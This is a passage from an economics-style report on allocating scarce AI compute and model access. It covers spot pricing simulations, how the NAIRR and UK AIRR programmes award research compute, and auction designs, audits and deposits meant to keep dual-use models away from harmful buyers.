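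Zhu then simulated a week on a fleet of 512 chips serving three models. The daily pattern of demand came from the public marketplace. On Wednesday, the launch of a new model doubled immediate demand for the large one, and on Friday, the electricity grid operator made the provider cut its power use for two hours. The benchmark was a version of current practice, with a fixed half price, a rate limit, and the same number of copies of each model loaded all week.

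| Policy | Profit compared with current practice | Immediate-service tokens that missed the promised speed |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | – | 0.25% |
| Changing prices only | +2.7% | 0.25% |
| Moving chips between models only | +5.2% | 0.02% |
| Both | +7.4% | 0.01% |
| Both, with perfect forecasts | +8.0% | 0.00% |

With ordinary forecasts, the provider achieved 93% of the gain it would have made with perfect ones. Profit rose by only 2.5% on the five days without special events, almost all of it from changing prices. On the day of the launch, the gain was 38.4%, but changing prices alone added little. Raising the spot price drove away work that could wait, but the provider needed more copies of the large model and could get them only by moving chips from other models. A provider that keeps charging half price and learns to move chips quickly would therefore get more than two thirds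 of the total gain.

The size of that gain also depends on the assumed penalty for failing to provide immediate service. Zhu set it at five times the price of each lost token, and avoiding these penalties accounted for $13,300 of the extra $25,600 in weekly profit. A provider whose customers are more forgiving would gain much less.

Buyers of spot work saw their gain after paying rise by 6.5%, whereas they lost overall in the example with 20 units. The provider served 6% more of their tokens because it could move chips to where they were needed. The buyers' average wait increased from 11 to 15 minutes, well within the two-hour deadline.

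The fleet, models, prices and events were illustrative, though the daily pattern of demand was not, and Zhu presents the percentages as a guide to magnitude, not a prediction for any provider. The simulated buyers never delay a purchase to get a lower price. Real customers would soon learn that prices are high in the evening and postpone work that can wait. This would flatten the peaks, as the provider wants, but its forecasts from past demand would no longer be accurate. The model also leaves out competitors, who could offer half price on the evening when this provider charges 78%.

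### Amazon's spot instances

Zhu recounts that Amazon introduced *spot instances* in 2009, which let cloud customers rent idle virtual machines at a price that varied with availability. In a 2013 paper that Zhu cites, Orna Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues found that the early prices did not always come from an open market. In 2017, Amazon Web Services announced that it was replacing bidding with smoothed prices, and promised simpler purchasing and fewer interruptions.

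Customers in a sealed auction can't see one another's bids, so they can't tell whether a high price reflects strong demand or a minimum set by the seller. The inference auction has the same weakness, because B's payment of 4 depends on group A's bids and prompts, which B never sees. A dishonest provider could claim that A's average bid was 4.9 and charge B that amount. B would have no grounds to complain, because it had offered 5. Publishing every bid afterwards would help a little, but B would also need to know which prompts shared a prefix, and many customers want to keep their prompts confidential.

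A spot price that the provider announces in advance doesn't require this trust. A buyer compares the price with the value of the work and doesn't need to know anything about other customers. The provider may still charge more than its costs justify, but the buyer can see the price and go elsewhere.

### What predictability is worth

A fixed price per token makes budgeting easier, but a customer may still not know the final bill because the provider can influence how many tokens the model uses. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies the provider's incentive to use more. In its example, a provider can run its model in a short mode that is right 70% of the time and costs $0.25 to run, or in a long reasoning mode that is right 90% of the time and costs $1. The user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents, so the short mode is worth $1.15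 after computing costs and the long mode $0.80. But a provider with a 25% margin on its costs earns 6 cents from the short mode and 25 cents from the long one. It can choose the long mode and still keep the customer if its competitors' offers are bad enough.

When providers earn more by computing more, they may run reasoning that a task doesn't need. In experiments, such choices made the market up to 19% inefficient. The problem is worse when chips are scarce, because needless reasoning for one customer also delays others. Under the proposed remedy, providers would compete for each task by offering a price and an expected quality, so they would no longer earn more simply by computing more.

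Providers can charge for actual use and still limit how much bills vary. McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Agora*, describe a system that charges GPU renters for the arithmetic, memory traffic and communication between chips that they use, as well as for time. On the same hardware, some jobs used up to 45 times as much of a single resource as others. The system keeps each bill between 25% and 150% of the flat price for the same rental because, they argue, some customers might rather pay more than face an unpredictable bill. The cap costs the provider some revenue from its heaviest users. The new prices usually reduce total revenue unless they attract light users who found the flat price too high.

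A provider could limit its spot price in a similar way. In Zhu's simulation, the spot price stayed within about 5 percentage points of 50% of the price of immediate service for most of the week and reached 78% during the two events. Promising never to exceed 80% would probably have cost the provider very little. Zhu also suggests publishing prices for the next few hours so that customers can plan.

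On this evidence, fixed tiers are a reasonable choice for most of the day. Over an ordinary Monday in Zhu's model, a fixed half price lost only 1.8% of the profit from spot work, and the entire loss came in the four evening hours when the fleet was full. A provider that rarely fills its fleet has little reason to give up a price list that its customers understand.

### Whose requests a price favours

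Both the inference auction and Zhu's model measure value by willingness to pay, so they favour requesters with more money. Suppose three students send requests with the same prefix and can afford to bid only 0.5 each, while a company bids 2 to have some advertising copy a little sooner. The company goes first and pays 0.5. If the students had more money and bid 4 each, the company would go last. The company's payment of 0.5 therefore depends on what the students can afford to bid, and may greatly understate how much the delay harms their work. The provider keeps the money, so the students get nothing for waiting.

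The auction limits this disadvantage because it changes only the order within a batch. Someone who bids nothing may be last in the batch but still gets an answer. A spot price, by contrast, can exclude poorer customers. In the example with 20 units of capacity, a laboratory that can pay 6 has a 40% chance of service under the rate limit and no chance at a price of 8. If its work is worth more to the public than the laboratory can pay, the higher price may not actually produce the extra 30 in total value.

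Fixed tiers also favour customers with money, since anyone who can pay double can buy priority. Access rules can depend on spending too. When OpenAI launched its flex tier, developers who had spent less with the company had to verify their identity to use o3, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Introduces 'Flex Processing'*. Setting the same rate limit for every account would be fairer to poor customers but would give everyone a reason to open more accounts.

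A provider could instead give each requester the same number of bidding credits and ban trading them. A high bid would then show that a request is urgent compared with the requester's other work, regardless of the requester's wealth. The bidding agents of Harris and colleagues already work with a fixed budget, so they might be adapted to spend credits. But VCG payments make honest bidding optimal only if bidders value what they don't spend. Credits have no use outside the auction, so a requester with nothing urgent to do would spend them on trivial work. Credits also reward creating fake accounts even more directly than rate limits, because a requester with ten accounts would have ten times the budget.

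## Research compute given out without payment

A government that gives researchers free computing time can't use a price to find out who needs it most. Two programmes that face this problem are the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot, launched in 2024 and coordinated by the National Science Foundation, and the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR), a set of public supercomputers. Both decide who gets time by judging written proposals.

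### Who may apply and how the programmes decide

In *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (2026), Dahan, Michael and colleagues explain that a NAIRR team must work at an eligible organisation in the United States, have a project with an AI component and make its results openly available. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page lists universities, non-profits, public agencies, and start-ups and small businesses with federal grants as eligible.

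Teams can send NAIRR a proposal of up to three pages at any time. At least two reviewers assess it in a roughly monthly round. They judge how well it fits the programme's priorities, whether the team is ready and experienced enough, whether the method is feasible, and whether the team needs the amount it requests. A committee of resource providers then matches successful projects to machines and may change the amounts. ALCF promises a decision by the end of the month, but Dahan and colleagues tell applicants to expect one within three months.

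The UK programme is open to researchers in universities, companies and public bodies. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, handles the applications and decides on them jointly with a government department. Researchers can apply for small awards at any time and for larger ones during occasional calls.

| Route | Award | Who judges | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR research | Up to 12 months | At least two reviewers | Monthly rounds |
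| NAIRR Start-Up | Capped amount, up to 3 months | Short review | Decision within 2 weeks |
| UK Gateway | 10,000 GPU hours over 3 months | Programme staff, then a partial lottery | Fortnightly rounds |
| UK Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 GPU hours over 6 months | Other applicants, then a partial lottery | Call closed in January 2026 |
| UK AI open access | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours over 6 or 12 months | Other applicants, then a partial lottery | Call closed in July 2026 |

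The last of these had a budget of up to 8 million GPU hours (*AI open access call*), enough for 160 of the smallest projects or only five of the largest.

A separate UK route for start-ups shows how far requests can exceed supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours in three months. Isambard-AI, the larger of the UK machines, has 5,448 chips and can supply about 12 million GPU hours in three months if they all run constantly. Start-ups alone asked for more than five times that amount, and the government doubled their allocation. But the first months after a launch may attract unusually many applications, and some start-ups may have asked for more than they needed.

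### What rounds gain and what they cost

A provider that answers each proposal immediately has to judge it against a forecast or against earlier proposals. If it collects proposals for a few weeks instead, it can compare them directly, and nobody gains by applying earlier or later within the round. In the earlier example with ten teams and one cluster, the best rule for immediate decisions based on ranks had an expected value of 0.733. Waiting for all ten proposals and picking the best raises that to 0.909.

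Making a round longer brings smaller and smaller gains. Suppose a programme receives four proposals a week, can support a quarter of them and judges their value perfectly. These values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a proposal waits half a round on average.

| Length of round | Average value of supported projects | After a loss of 1% per week of waiting | After a loss of 3% per week |
|---|---|---|---|
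| 1 week | 0.800 | 0.796 | 0.788 |
| 2 weeks | 0.833 | 0.825 | 0.808 |
| 4 weeks | 0.853 | 0.836 | 0.802 |
| 12 weeks | 0.867 | 0.815 | 0.711 |

Four-week rounds are best if proposals lose 1% of their value for each week they wait, and two-week rounds are best if they lose 3%. A programme that already knew the distribution of proposal values would not need rounds. It could immediately accept every proposal worth more than 0.75, for an average value of 0.875, provided it could handle accepting more in some weeks than in others.

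The UK has shortened its rounds for small awards. In November 2025, UKRI aimed to review Gateway proposals monthly and give successful teams access within two months. By October 2026, it aimed for fortnightly rounds and access after about one month, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Larger awards take longer. The AI open access call closed on 17 July 2026, and no project could start before 24 August, so even a team that applied on the last day waited over five weeks.

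Rounds also make a team's chances depend on who else applies in the same fortnight. UKRI doesn't automatically reconsider unsuccessful Gateway proposals, so a good one may fail in a strong round while a weaker one succeeds two weeks later.

### Asking for more than a team needs

Free compute gives teams a reason to exaggerate how much they need. Suppose a programme has 100 units and two teams each need 60. If it cuts all requests by the same proportion, each team gets 50. But if one team asks for 90 and the other for 60, the first gets 90/150 of the supply, the full 60 it needs, and the honest team gets 40. If both ask for 90, they each get 50 again, and the programme no longer knows what either of them needs.

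The programme can remove this gain by dividing the supply equally, capping each team's share at its request, and sharing anything left over among the rest. A team that asks for 90 then gets 50, the same as if it had asked for 60. If one team needs only 30, it gets 30 and the other gets its full 60. A team gains nothing by misreporting its need, because asking for more can only add compute it can't use and asking for less can only leave it short.

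This rule ignores merit, and it can waste compute if a project that needs 60 units achieves nothing with 50. A team can also cheat by splitting its request. If it files two requests for 30 units each while the other team asks for 60, it gets both in full and leaves the other team with 40. UKRI lets a researcher submit any number of Gateway applications as long as each stands alone. On the larger Innovator route, a researcher could lead only one application, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*.

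NAIRR relies mainly on making teams justify the amount of compute they request. A 2024 version of NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on requests but said that a good project might get only part of what it asked for if a machine was oversubscribed. In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (2025), Michael and Middelkoop tell applicants to "show your math". One of their examples of a poor request asks for 18,000 hours on machines with four GPUs each, or 72,000 GPU hours. It cites earlier experiments that used 500 to 2,000 GPU hours but doesn't say how many such experiments the team plans or how they add up to the total.

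One request rated excellent lists 200 training runs across four tasks, at a measured 500 GPU hours per run. Reviewers can check the hours per run against published work, but the number of runs is the team's own estimate, and a team that wants more compute can plan more runs. Reviewers can also miss arithmetic errors. Another request rated excellent, for access to an OpenAI model, gives a monthly cost of $1,335, although its token counts and prices add up to $1,375.

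The UK programme limits exaggeration in two other ways. It caps a Gateway award at 10,000 hours, so asking for more is pointless. It also requires companies, but not universities, to pay for part of their projects. On the Gateway route, free compute can make up at most 25% of a large company's eligible costs for experimental development, so a large company that wants £100,000 of compute must have a project costing at least £400,000 and find the other £300,000 itself. UKRI imposes the cost-sharing rule to comply with subsidy law, but it also makes an inflated request more expensive.

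### Credits that make teams choose

When teams share a cluster all year, each can give up compute time in an ordinary week to get it in an urgent one. They can make this trade by bidding with credits, like those suggested earlier for language-model requests. Researchers call such credits an *artificial currency*.

Suppose two teams bid for one cluster every week for a year. A week is equally likely to be worth any amount between 0 and 1 credit to each team, independently of other weeks and of the other team. The higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. If both bid honestly, each wins about 26 weeks and pays an average of 1/3 of a credit per win, so the programme gives each team 26/3, or about 8.7, credits.

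| A team's strategy against an honest rival | Weeks won | Average value per week won | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid the true value | 26 | 0.67 | 17.3 |
| Bid 1 every week | 17 | 0.50 | 8.7 |

A team that bids 1 every week pays the rival's bid, which averages half a credit, so it runs out of credits after about 17 weeks. By then it has used the cluster in good and bad weeks alike, and the rival has the cluster to itself for the rest of the year.

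The budget is sized so that an honest team expects to have almost no credits left at the end, which reduces the temptation to spend spare credits on trivial work. Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer used artificial currency to convert one-off mechanisms with money into repeated mechanisms without it. The original mechanism must make honesty a team's best policy on average when the others are honest, and the converted one approximately keeps this property. Yin, Agrawal and Zeevi (2022) point out in *Online Allocation and Learning in the Presence of Strategic Agents* that the conversion depends on knowing the true distribution of the teams' values.

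In the example, the programme needs to know this distribution to set the budget. If it assumed the weeks were worth half as much and gave each team 4.3 credits, honest bidders would run out about halfway through the year. Even with the right budget of 8.7 credits, an honest team's spending would typically differ from the budget by about 1.7 credits, or 20%. Over ten years of weekly bidding, this difference would shrink to about 6%. Credits therefore suit a cluster that teams share every day much better than a grant they apply for once a year.

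### When the programme must also learn what teams value

Yin and colleagues study a programme that gives out T items, such as weeks on a cluster, one at a time without using money or credits. Each of n teams must end up with a fixed share. The teams' values all come independently from the same distribution, which the programme doesn't know.

Giving each week to the team that reports the higher value gives teams a reason to lie. In Yin and colleagues' example, two teams are each due half of the items, and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the items are 52 weeks, honest reports would give each team a total value of 17.3. If one team instead reports 1 whenever its true value is above a half and 0 otherwise, it gets its best 26 weeks and a total of 19.5, while the honest team's total falls to 13.

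Their mechanism learns from the reports and checks them at the same time:

1. The programme pools all past reports and calculates a handicap for each team, so that each should receive its due share.
2. It gives each item to the team with the highest sum of reported value and handicap, and it recalculates the handicaps at intervals that double in length.
3. In every round, it compares the distribution of each team's reports with that of all the others. If the gap exceeds a limit that tightens over time, the whole allocation stops.

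Two guarantees follow, each with probability at least 1 − δ, where the programme chooses δ. If the other teams are honest, a team can gain at most on the order of √(nT log(nT/δ)) by lying. If every team is honest, each team's total falls short of its expected total under the best policy for a known distribution by at most the same order. Both limits grow more slowly than T, so the possible gain and loss per item shrink towards zero as T grows.

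These guarantees are too loose to be useful for a small programme. With two teams, 52 weeks and a δ of 5%, the formula's limit on the shortfall is just under 400, but an honest team's total is only about 17. With the limit used in the proof, the check would need about 86,000 rounds to catch even the team that reports only zeros and ones. That might be acceptable for software that assigns thousands of small jobs a day. The check also flags any unusual team as dishonest. A flood-forecasting group may truly need the cluster very badly for two weeks a year and hardly at all otherwise, and its reports could end the allocation for everyone.

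### How reliably reviewers rank proposals

Credits and fixed shares help teams decide when to use compute, but somebody still has to decide which teams deserve it, and reviewers often disagree about this. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and showed no agreement on the quality of the same application. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the study tested whether reviewers could tell good proposals apart, which is harder than spotting bad ones.

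The AI conference NeurIPS ran a similar test on papers in 2014, which Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Two committees independently judged the same 166 papers and disagreed on about a quarter of them. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

More reviews per proposal help, but not much when proposals are close in quality. Suppose a single reviewer's rating typically differs from a proposal's true quality by one star out of five, and reviewers' errors are independent.

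| True difference between two proposals | Better one scores higher with 2 reviews each | Better one scores higher with 5 reviews each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 stars | 69% | 79% |
| 0.1 stars | 54% | 56% |

For its larger awards, the UK programme requires applicants to review each other's proposals, which provides about five reviews per proposal without recruiting outside experts. According to *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, each applicant reviews up to five other proposals within three to four weeks, and UKRI rejects the application of anyone who is late. UKRI does not match reviewers to proposals by expertise, so a fusion specialist may have to judge a medical imaging project.

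Applicants could mark down their rivals to improve their own chances. UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review* (2025) explains that the programme divides applicants into two groups, and each reviews only the other's proposals. Each group also has its own share of the budget, so a harsh review can't free up compute for the reviewer. UKRI can reject an applicant who gives consistently low scores without justification. These rules remove the reason to be harsh but offer little reward for being careful, and two applicants in different groups could still agree to praise each other's proposals if each were assigned the other's. Because the budgets are separate, the programme may also support a proposal in one group that is weaker than one it rejects in the other.

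### Drawing lots near the cut-off

After the reviews, UKRI sorts proposals into three tiers. Proposals in the top tier get compute first, those in the middle tier may get what remains, and those in the bottom tier get nothing. If a tier has more good proposals than the budget allows, UKRI can choose among them partly by lot. On the Gateway route, first-time users in the top tier have priority. Suppose the programme can support 20 projects of equal size, with 12 proposals in the top tier and 20 in the middle. All 12 in the top tier succeed. If UKRI fills the other eight places by lot, each proposal in the middle tier has a 40% chance.

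The case for a lottery is that small differences in score are mostly noise. In the illustration above, where each proposal has five reviews, choosing the higher-scoring of two proposals that differ by 0.1 stars improves quality by only 0.006 stars on average compared with tossing a coin. Reviewers also can't favour a famous university in a draw, and a panel doesn't have to debate proposals it can't tell apart.

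The winners and losers of a lottery in a tier differ only by chance, so a programme could also measure how much the compute contributed to their research by following both groups for a few years. The UK expects both successful and unsuccessful applicants to a cloud computing pilot to take part in surveys and interviews, according to *Cloud access call*.

The case against a lottery for middle-tier proposals is strongest when that tier is wide. If two proposals differ by half a star, choosing the higher-scoring one yields 0.14 stars more than a coin toss, over 20 times the gain when they differ by 0.1 stars. Reviewers' biases may also just shift to the choice of which proposals enter the draw. A lottery also rewards repeated attempts. A team with a 40% chance in each round has a 78% chance of winning at least once in three rounds, although everyone's odds fall if all the losers apply again.

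A lottery seems reasonable for proposals whose scores are too close to separate, as long as the programme keeps that group small. The lottery should also account for the size of each request. In the AI open access call, one request for 1.4 million GPU hours could use as much compute as 28 of the smallest projects, so drawing it early could leave many other teams with nothing.

### A small award before a large one

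A programme can also learn about a team by giving it a little compute first. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project needs 150,000 GPU hours, which would be worth 150 to other teams. The project has a 50% chance of working, which would make it worth 300, and is otherwise worth nothing. Granting all the hours at once has an expected net value of 0.5 × 300 − 150 = 0. If the first 10,000 hours reveal whether the project works, the programme can stop there half the time, and the expected net value rises to 0.5 × (300 − 140) − 10 = 70.

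The gain depends on how well the trial separates good projects from bad ones. If 30% of the bad projects also pass, the gain falls to 49. If they all pass, the gain falls to zero, and the programme has only delayed the grant.

Both countries award compute in stages. NAIRR's Start-Up awards let a team test its software and measure how much compute it needs before it makes a full request. In the UK, UKRI expected Innovator applicants to have used a smaller award first. If they hadn't, it treated the first month as a trial and held back the rest of the compute until the team had shown that its plan was feasible and scalable. Winners of one research fellowship must request 10,000 Gateway hours for test runs before they start, according to UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource*.

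UKRI's example of such proof is that the project has consumed at least 10,000 GPU hours. This shows that a team can run its software on the machine, which is useful because some teams can't. But a team with a poor idea can use 10,000 hours as easily as a team with a good one. A better test would be whether the team achieved a result it predicted in its proposal, such as a certain accuracy after a certain amount of training, though checking this would take more of the reviewers' time.

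A similar problem affects top-ups. A Gateway team that has used over 90% of its hours can ask once for another 50%, if enough time remains. This lets honest teams start with a modest award, knowing they can get more, but it also gives a team that has used only 80% a reason to run pointless jobs to pass 90%.

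## Selling access when a buyer can harm others

A research programme that backs a weak project wastes some GPU hours, but a seller of missiles has to worry about what the buyer will do with them. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil. Keeping a working nuclear arsenal would have cost it more than $5 billion a year by one estimate, and several countries wanted to buy weapons or nuclear material. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that someone else would get them, and Ukraine agreed to give up its weapons. In 1994, the United States gave it $350 million to help dismantle them and another $350 million in economic aid, and Russia is thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukraine's debt.

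*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) models an auction in which a sale to one buyer can harm others. In the model, the seller can earn more by refusing to sell than by selling, if it can charge those who fear the sale.

### When losing bidders suffer from the sale

In the model, a seller has one indivisible good and several possible buyers. Each buyer puts a value on the good. If one of them buys it, each of the others suffers a loss that depends on who buys and who suffers. Such a loss is an *externality*, a gain or loss that an allocation causes to someone who is not party to it. If nobody buys, nobody gains or loses. In the simplest version, everyone knows all the values and losses.

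A bidder who stays out of an ordinary auction gains and loses nothing, but here it still suffers if a dangerous rival wins. The harm depends on what the seller does when that bidder stays out, so the seller can choose each bidder's *outside option* (the result of not taking part) as part of the auction's design. In Jehiel and colleagues' model, the only restrictions are that the seller cannot take money from bidders who refuse to take part or force the good on them.

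Suppose that buyer A values a good at 10, and that A's purchase would harm B and C by 8 each. B and C have no use for the good themselves. Selling to A would produce a gain of 10 and a total harm of 16, so withholding the good is efficient. However, A would win a standard second-price auction, because B and C would each bid at most 8 to keep the good from A.

If the loss were 12 each, B and C would each rather outbid A than let A win, but each would prefer the other to pay. *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) compares this to a war of attrition. If each holds back hoping the other will bid, A gets the good.

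### How the seller gets paid for not selling

When B and C would each lose 8 if A bought the good, the seller can offer to keep it if each pays just under 8, and announce that it will sell to A if either refuses. If C accepts, B will pay too, because refusing would mean losing 8 when A buys. C pays for the same reason. The seller collects almost 16, compared with the 10 it could get from A.

B must also have a reason to accept if it expects C to refuse. If C refuses, the seller sells to A whatever B does, so the seller gives B a token payment for taking part. B is then slightly better off accepting whether C accepts or refuses, so it can't gain by waiting for C to pay for both of them.

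In general, the seller threatens each buyer with a sale to whichever rival would hurt that buyer most. The seller's revenue is the sum of these worst losses, plus the net value of the best sale if that value is positive. A sale's net value is the buyer's own value minus everyone else's losses. The last row of the table adds a buyer D, who values the good at 1 and whose purchase would cause B and C losses of 12 each.

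| Situation | Who gets the good | A pays | B and C each pay | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A values the good at 10 | Nobody | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| A values the good at 20 | A | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| A values the good at 20, and D also wants it | A | 20 | 4 | 28 |

In the last row, B and C each pay the seller 4 to choose A instead of D, then lose another 8 from A's purchase. They each lose 12 in total and receive nothing. The seller earns 8 more than in the row above only because a worse buyer is interested.

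### Why a provider should not copy this

The outcome is efficient, since the seller sells only when the buyer's value exceeds the total losses of the others. But in the first row B and C are as badly off as if A had bought the good, because they have paid the seller the full value of the harm they avoided. If an AI laboratory did this with a model that finds software flaws, it would be asking hospitals and banks to pay it not to sell to extortionists, which most people would consider extortion.

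The threat must also be believable, so the provider has to be willing to sell to the most harmful requester. If a hospital can't raise the money, or doesn't believe the threat, the gang gets the model. The provider would also profit from attracting dangerous applicants, as the seller does from D.

The seller's promise not to sell is harder to believe than its threat. After collecting 16 from B and C, it still has the good and could sell it to A for another 10. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can commit to the announced rules, and Ukraine did so by destroying weapons. Their auction has one good and one winner, whereas an AI provider can sell access to the same model to many customers at once, and again next month.

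Choosing a safe buyer may not help if that buyer can resell. In Jehiel and Moldovanu's model, owners can resell the good until a deadline, and nobody can commit to future actions. The same buyer ends up with the good regardless of who owned it first, and that buyer may not be the best owner. In their example with four firms, the final owner's net value is 6.1, while another firm's would have been 6.5.

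The larger problem for AI is that most potential victims take no part in the sale. Patients and bank customers don't know that a gang wants access, and a provider couldn't collect a payment from each of them. If the seller in the example could charge only B, it would earn 8 by withholding the good and 10 by selling to A, so it would sell. A provider that cares only about revenue therefore either charges people who fear harm for withholding access or ignores the harm to anyone it can't charge.

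### Destroying the good instead of keeping it

Jehiel and colleagues assume that an unsold good harms nobody. *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons* (Lu, 2006) drops this assumption and lets the seller destroy the good, either as the final outcome or as a threat. Destroying the good differs from leaving it unsold when others fear the seller itself.

Suppose that B and C would each lose 2 if the seller kept the good, and that the seller has no use for it. They would then pay only 6 each, or 12 in total, to prevent a sale to A, but 8 each, or 16 in total, to have the good destroyed. Destroying it is therefore best for the seller if doing so costs less than 4.

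A longer version, *Unifying Identity-Specific and Financial Externalities in Auction Design* (Lu, 2007), shows that a seller's revenue can rise with the harm that others expect if the seller keeps the good. If B and C each expected to lose 20 from this, the seller could charge them a total of 40 to destroy the good. Lu suggests that this helps explain why North Korea tries to convince other countries that its nuclear weapons are very powerful.

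Lu also shows how to run such an auction when bidders' values are private but everyone knows the harms. Each bidder pays an entry fee equal to the worst loss it fears, and a losing bidder receives a payment equal to the loss it actually suffers. Bidders can then ignore the harm when they bid, and bidding honestly is optimal in a second-price auction among similar bidders.

Deleting a dangerous AI model, or removing its dangerous ability, is less final than destroying a missile for two reasons. The provider's staff would still know how to train another, and paying a laboratory to destroy one model could encourage it, or a competitor, to build the next.

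### When the highest bid comes from the most harmful requester

An auction that ignores harm can do unlimited damage. *Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about advertising, where the highest bidder for people's attention may be selling a fake medicine. Model access has the same problem when a gang outbids a hospital, as in the earlier example.

A higher price can also increase the share of customers who intend harm. In this invented example, the values that 90 defenders place on access are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those of 10 attackers are spread evenly from 0 to 400. Each attacker who gets access causes its victims losses of 400. The last column shows the defenders' benefit minus these losses, leaving out the attackers' gains.

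| Price | Defenders who buy | Attackers who buy | Attackers' share of buyers | Defenders' benefit minus victims' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 500 |
| 50 | 45 | 8.75 | 16% | −125 |
| 90 | 9 | 7.75 | 46% | −2,245 |
| 100 | 0 | 7.5 | 100% | −3,000 |

Raising the price from 0 to 90 excludes nine tenths of the defenders but fewer than a quarter of the attackers. Economists call this *adverse selection* because the terms of the sale attract the customers the seller least wants.

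The result depends on misuse being lucrative. If attackers had little to gain and would pay at most 20, a price of 20 would exclude all of them and only a fifth of the defenders. But the problem probably grows as models improve. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that more sophisticated knowledge makes a model both more valuable to professionals and more dangerous if misused. For example, an ability that saves a security team a month of work could save a criminal a month too.

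The provider can't solve this by rejecting suspiciously high bids. Jehiel and colleagues prove that in any auction where buyers do best by bidding honestly, a higher value can never lower a buyer's chance of getting the good. If the provider served buyers who bid 80 and refused those who bid 300, attackers who would have bid 300 would bid 80 instead.

### Who knows the harm

A welfare rule avoids adverse selection by subtracting expected harm from benefit, as in the basic test B − H > λs. With one good to sell, the provider would choose the requester with the highest B − H and sell to nobody if B − H were negative for everyone. In the first example, requester A scores 10 − 16 = −6 and gets nothing, whether or not requesters B and C can pay.

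To use this rule, the provider has to know H. The victims know what they could lose but usually not who will attack them, and the requester, who knows its own intentions best, has no reason to reveal them. Jehiel and colleagues also study buyers who privately know both how much they value the good and how much harm they would do. A buyer's harm to others doesn't change what it would pay, so two buyers with the same value but different harms will both make whichever report gets them the better deal. The seller therefore can't make a buyer's chance of getting the good depend on the harm it reports.

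In their example, there are two buyers, and each one's value for the good and the harm it would do to the other are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The seller earns the most by selling to the buyer with the higher value if that value is above 0.75, and otherwise keeping the good. The seller may therefore sell to a buyer who values the good at 0.8 and would do harm of 1, but not to a harmless buyer who values it at 0.7. The seller's expected revenue is 1.11, compared with 0.42 if neither buyer could harm the other, because even a buyer with no chance of winning pays 0.375 for protection.

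A provider that cared about welfare instead of revenue would have the same problem. Without other evidence, it could subtract only the average harm of 0.5 from the value a buyer places on access, so it would also sell to the buyer whose value is 0.8. Identity checks before the sale or an investigation afterwards could provide such evidence.

Parker and colleagues propose investigating bidders. In one version, the seller runs an ordinary auction, then audits the winner and charges a penalty equal to the harm it caused. A bidder who expects this will bid its value minus the harm it expects to do. In the earlier example, the hospital would still bid 200, but the gang, which values access at 500, would stay away if its victims would lose 2,000. The highest bid then comes from the requester with the greatest net benefit, and the seller does not have to estimate harm in advance.

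In another version, everyone who enters the auction faces a possible penalty, and it can be right to deter even bidders who would do more good than harm. Suppose two applicants want one place, and each is equally likely to be a good project with a net value of 10 or a more lucrative project that does some harm and always outbids a good one. Under Parker and colleagues' formula, the seller should keep lucrative projects out if their net value is below 6.7. The place would then stay empty a quarter of the time, when both applicants are lucrative, but a lucrative project would never displace a better one.

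Parker and colleagues have tested audits only in simulations. They used posts from X and research on advertising to estimate that auditing political advertisements on one platform would produce gains of $1 million to $10 million a month, a figure they call illustrative. Model access would be harder to audit than an advertisement, which anyone can look at. Investigators would have to trace an attack to a particular requester, who may have used the model only to find the flaw and carried out the rest of the attack elsewhere.

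### What a deposit can deter

A gang that the provider catches is unlikely to pay a penalty, so the provider could require a deposit in advance and keep it if it detects misuse. Suppose misuse would earn a requester $1 million and the provider detects it one time in five. A misuser then loses a fifth of the deposit on average, so the deposit deters misuse only if it is more than $5 million. In general, the deposit must exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection. If detection also took away the gain, a deposit of just over $4 million would be enough.

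Honest requesters get their money back but can't use it in the meantime. The last column assumes that this costs them 10% a year.

| Chance of detecting misuse | Deposit needed to deter a gain of $1 million | Yearly cost to an honest requester |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2 million | $200,000 |
| 20% | $5 million | $500,000 |
| 5% | $20 million | $2 million |

A small security firm that would gain $300,000 a year from access would refuse to leave a $5 million deposit, even if a bank would lend it the money. If the provider wrongly took the deposits of 1% of honest requesters each year, honest requesters would each lose another $50,000 a year on average. A large bank could bear these costs, but a town hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software could not.

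The same deposit won't stop a richer attacker. Somebody who expects to steal $20 million would accept an average loss of $1 million, and a foreign intelligence service may not be after money at all. So a deposit of $5 million excludes small defenders and admits the most dangerous attackers, much as a high price does. Its one advantage over a price is that it costs a misuser more than an honest requester with the same access.

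Deposits work better when the provider also limits what a requester can gain from misuse. If restricted access kept that gain below $100,000, a deposit of $500,000 would be enough at the same rate of detection, and $200,000 would be enough if monitoring caught half of all misuse. That is still a lot for a volunteer, but many companies could afford it. The provider should also give forfeited deposits to victims or a charity, since keeping them would give it a reason to accuse honest customers.

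### Requesters who cannot pay for the damage

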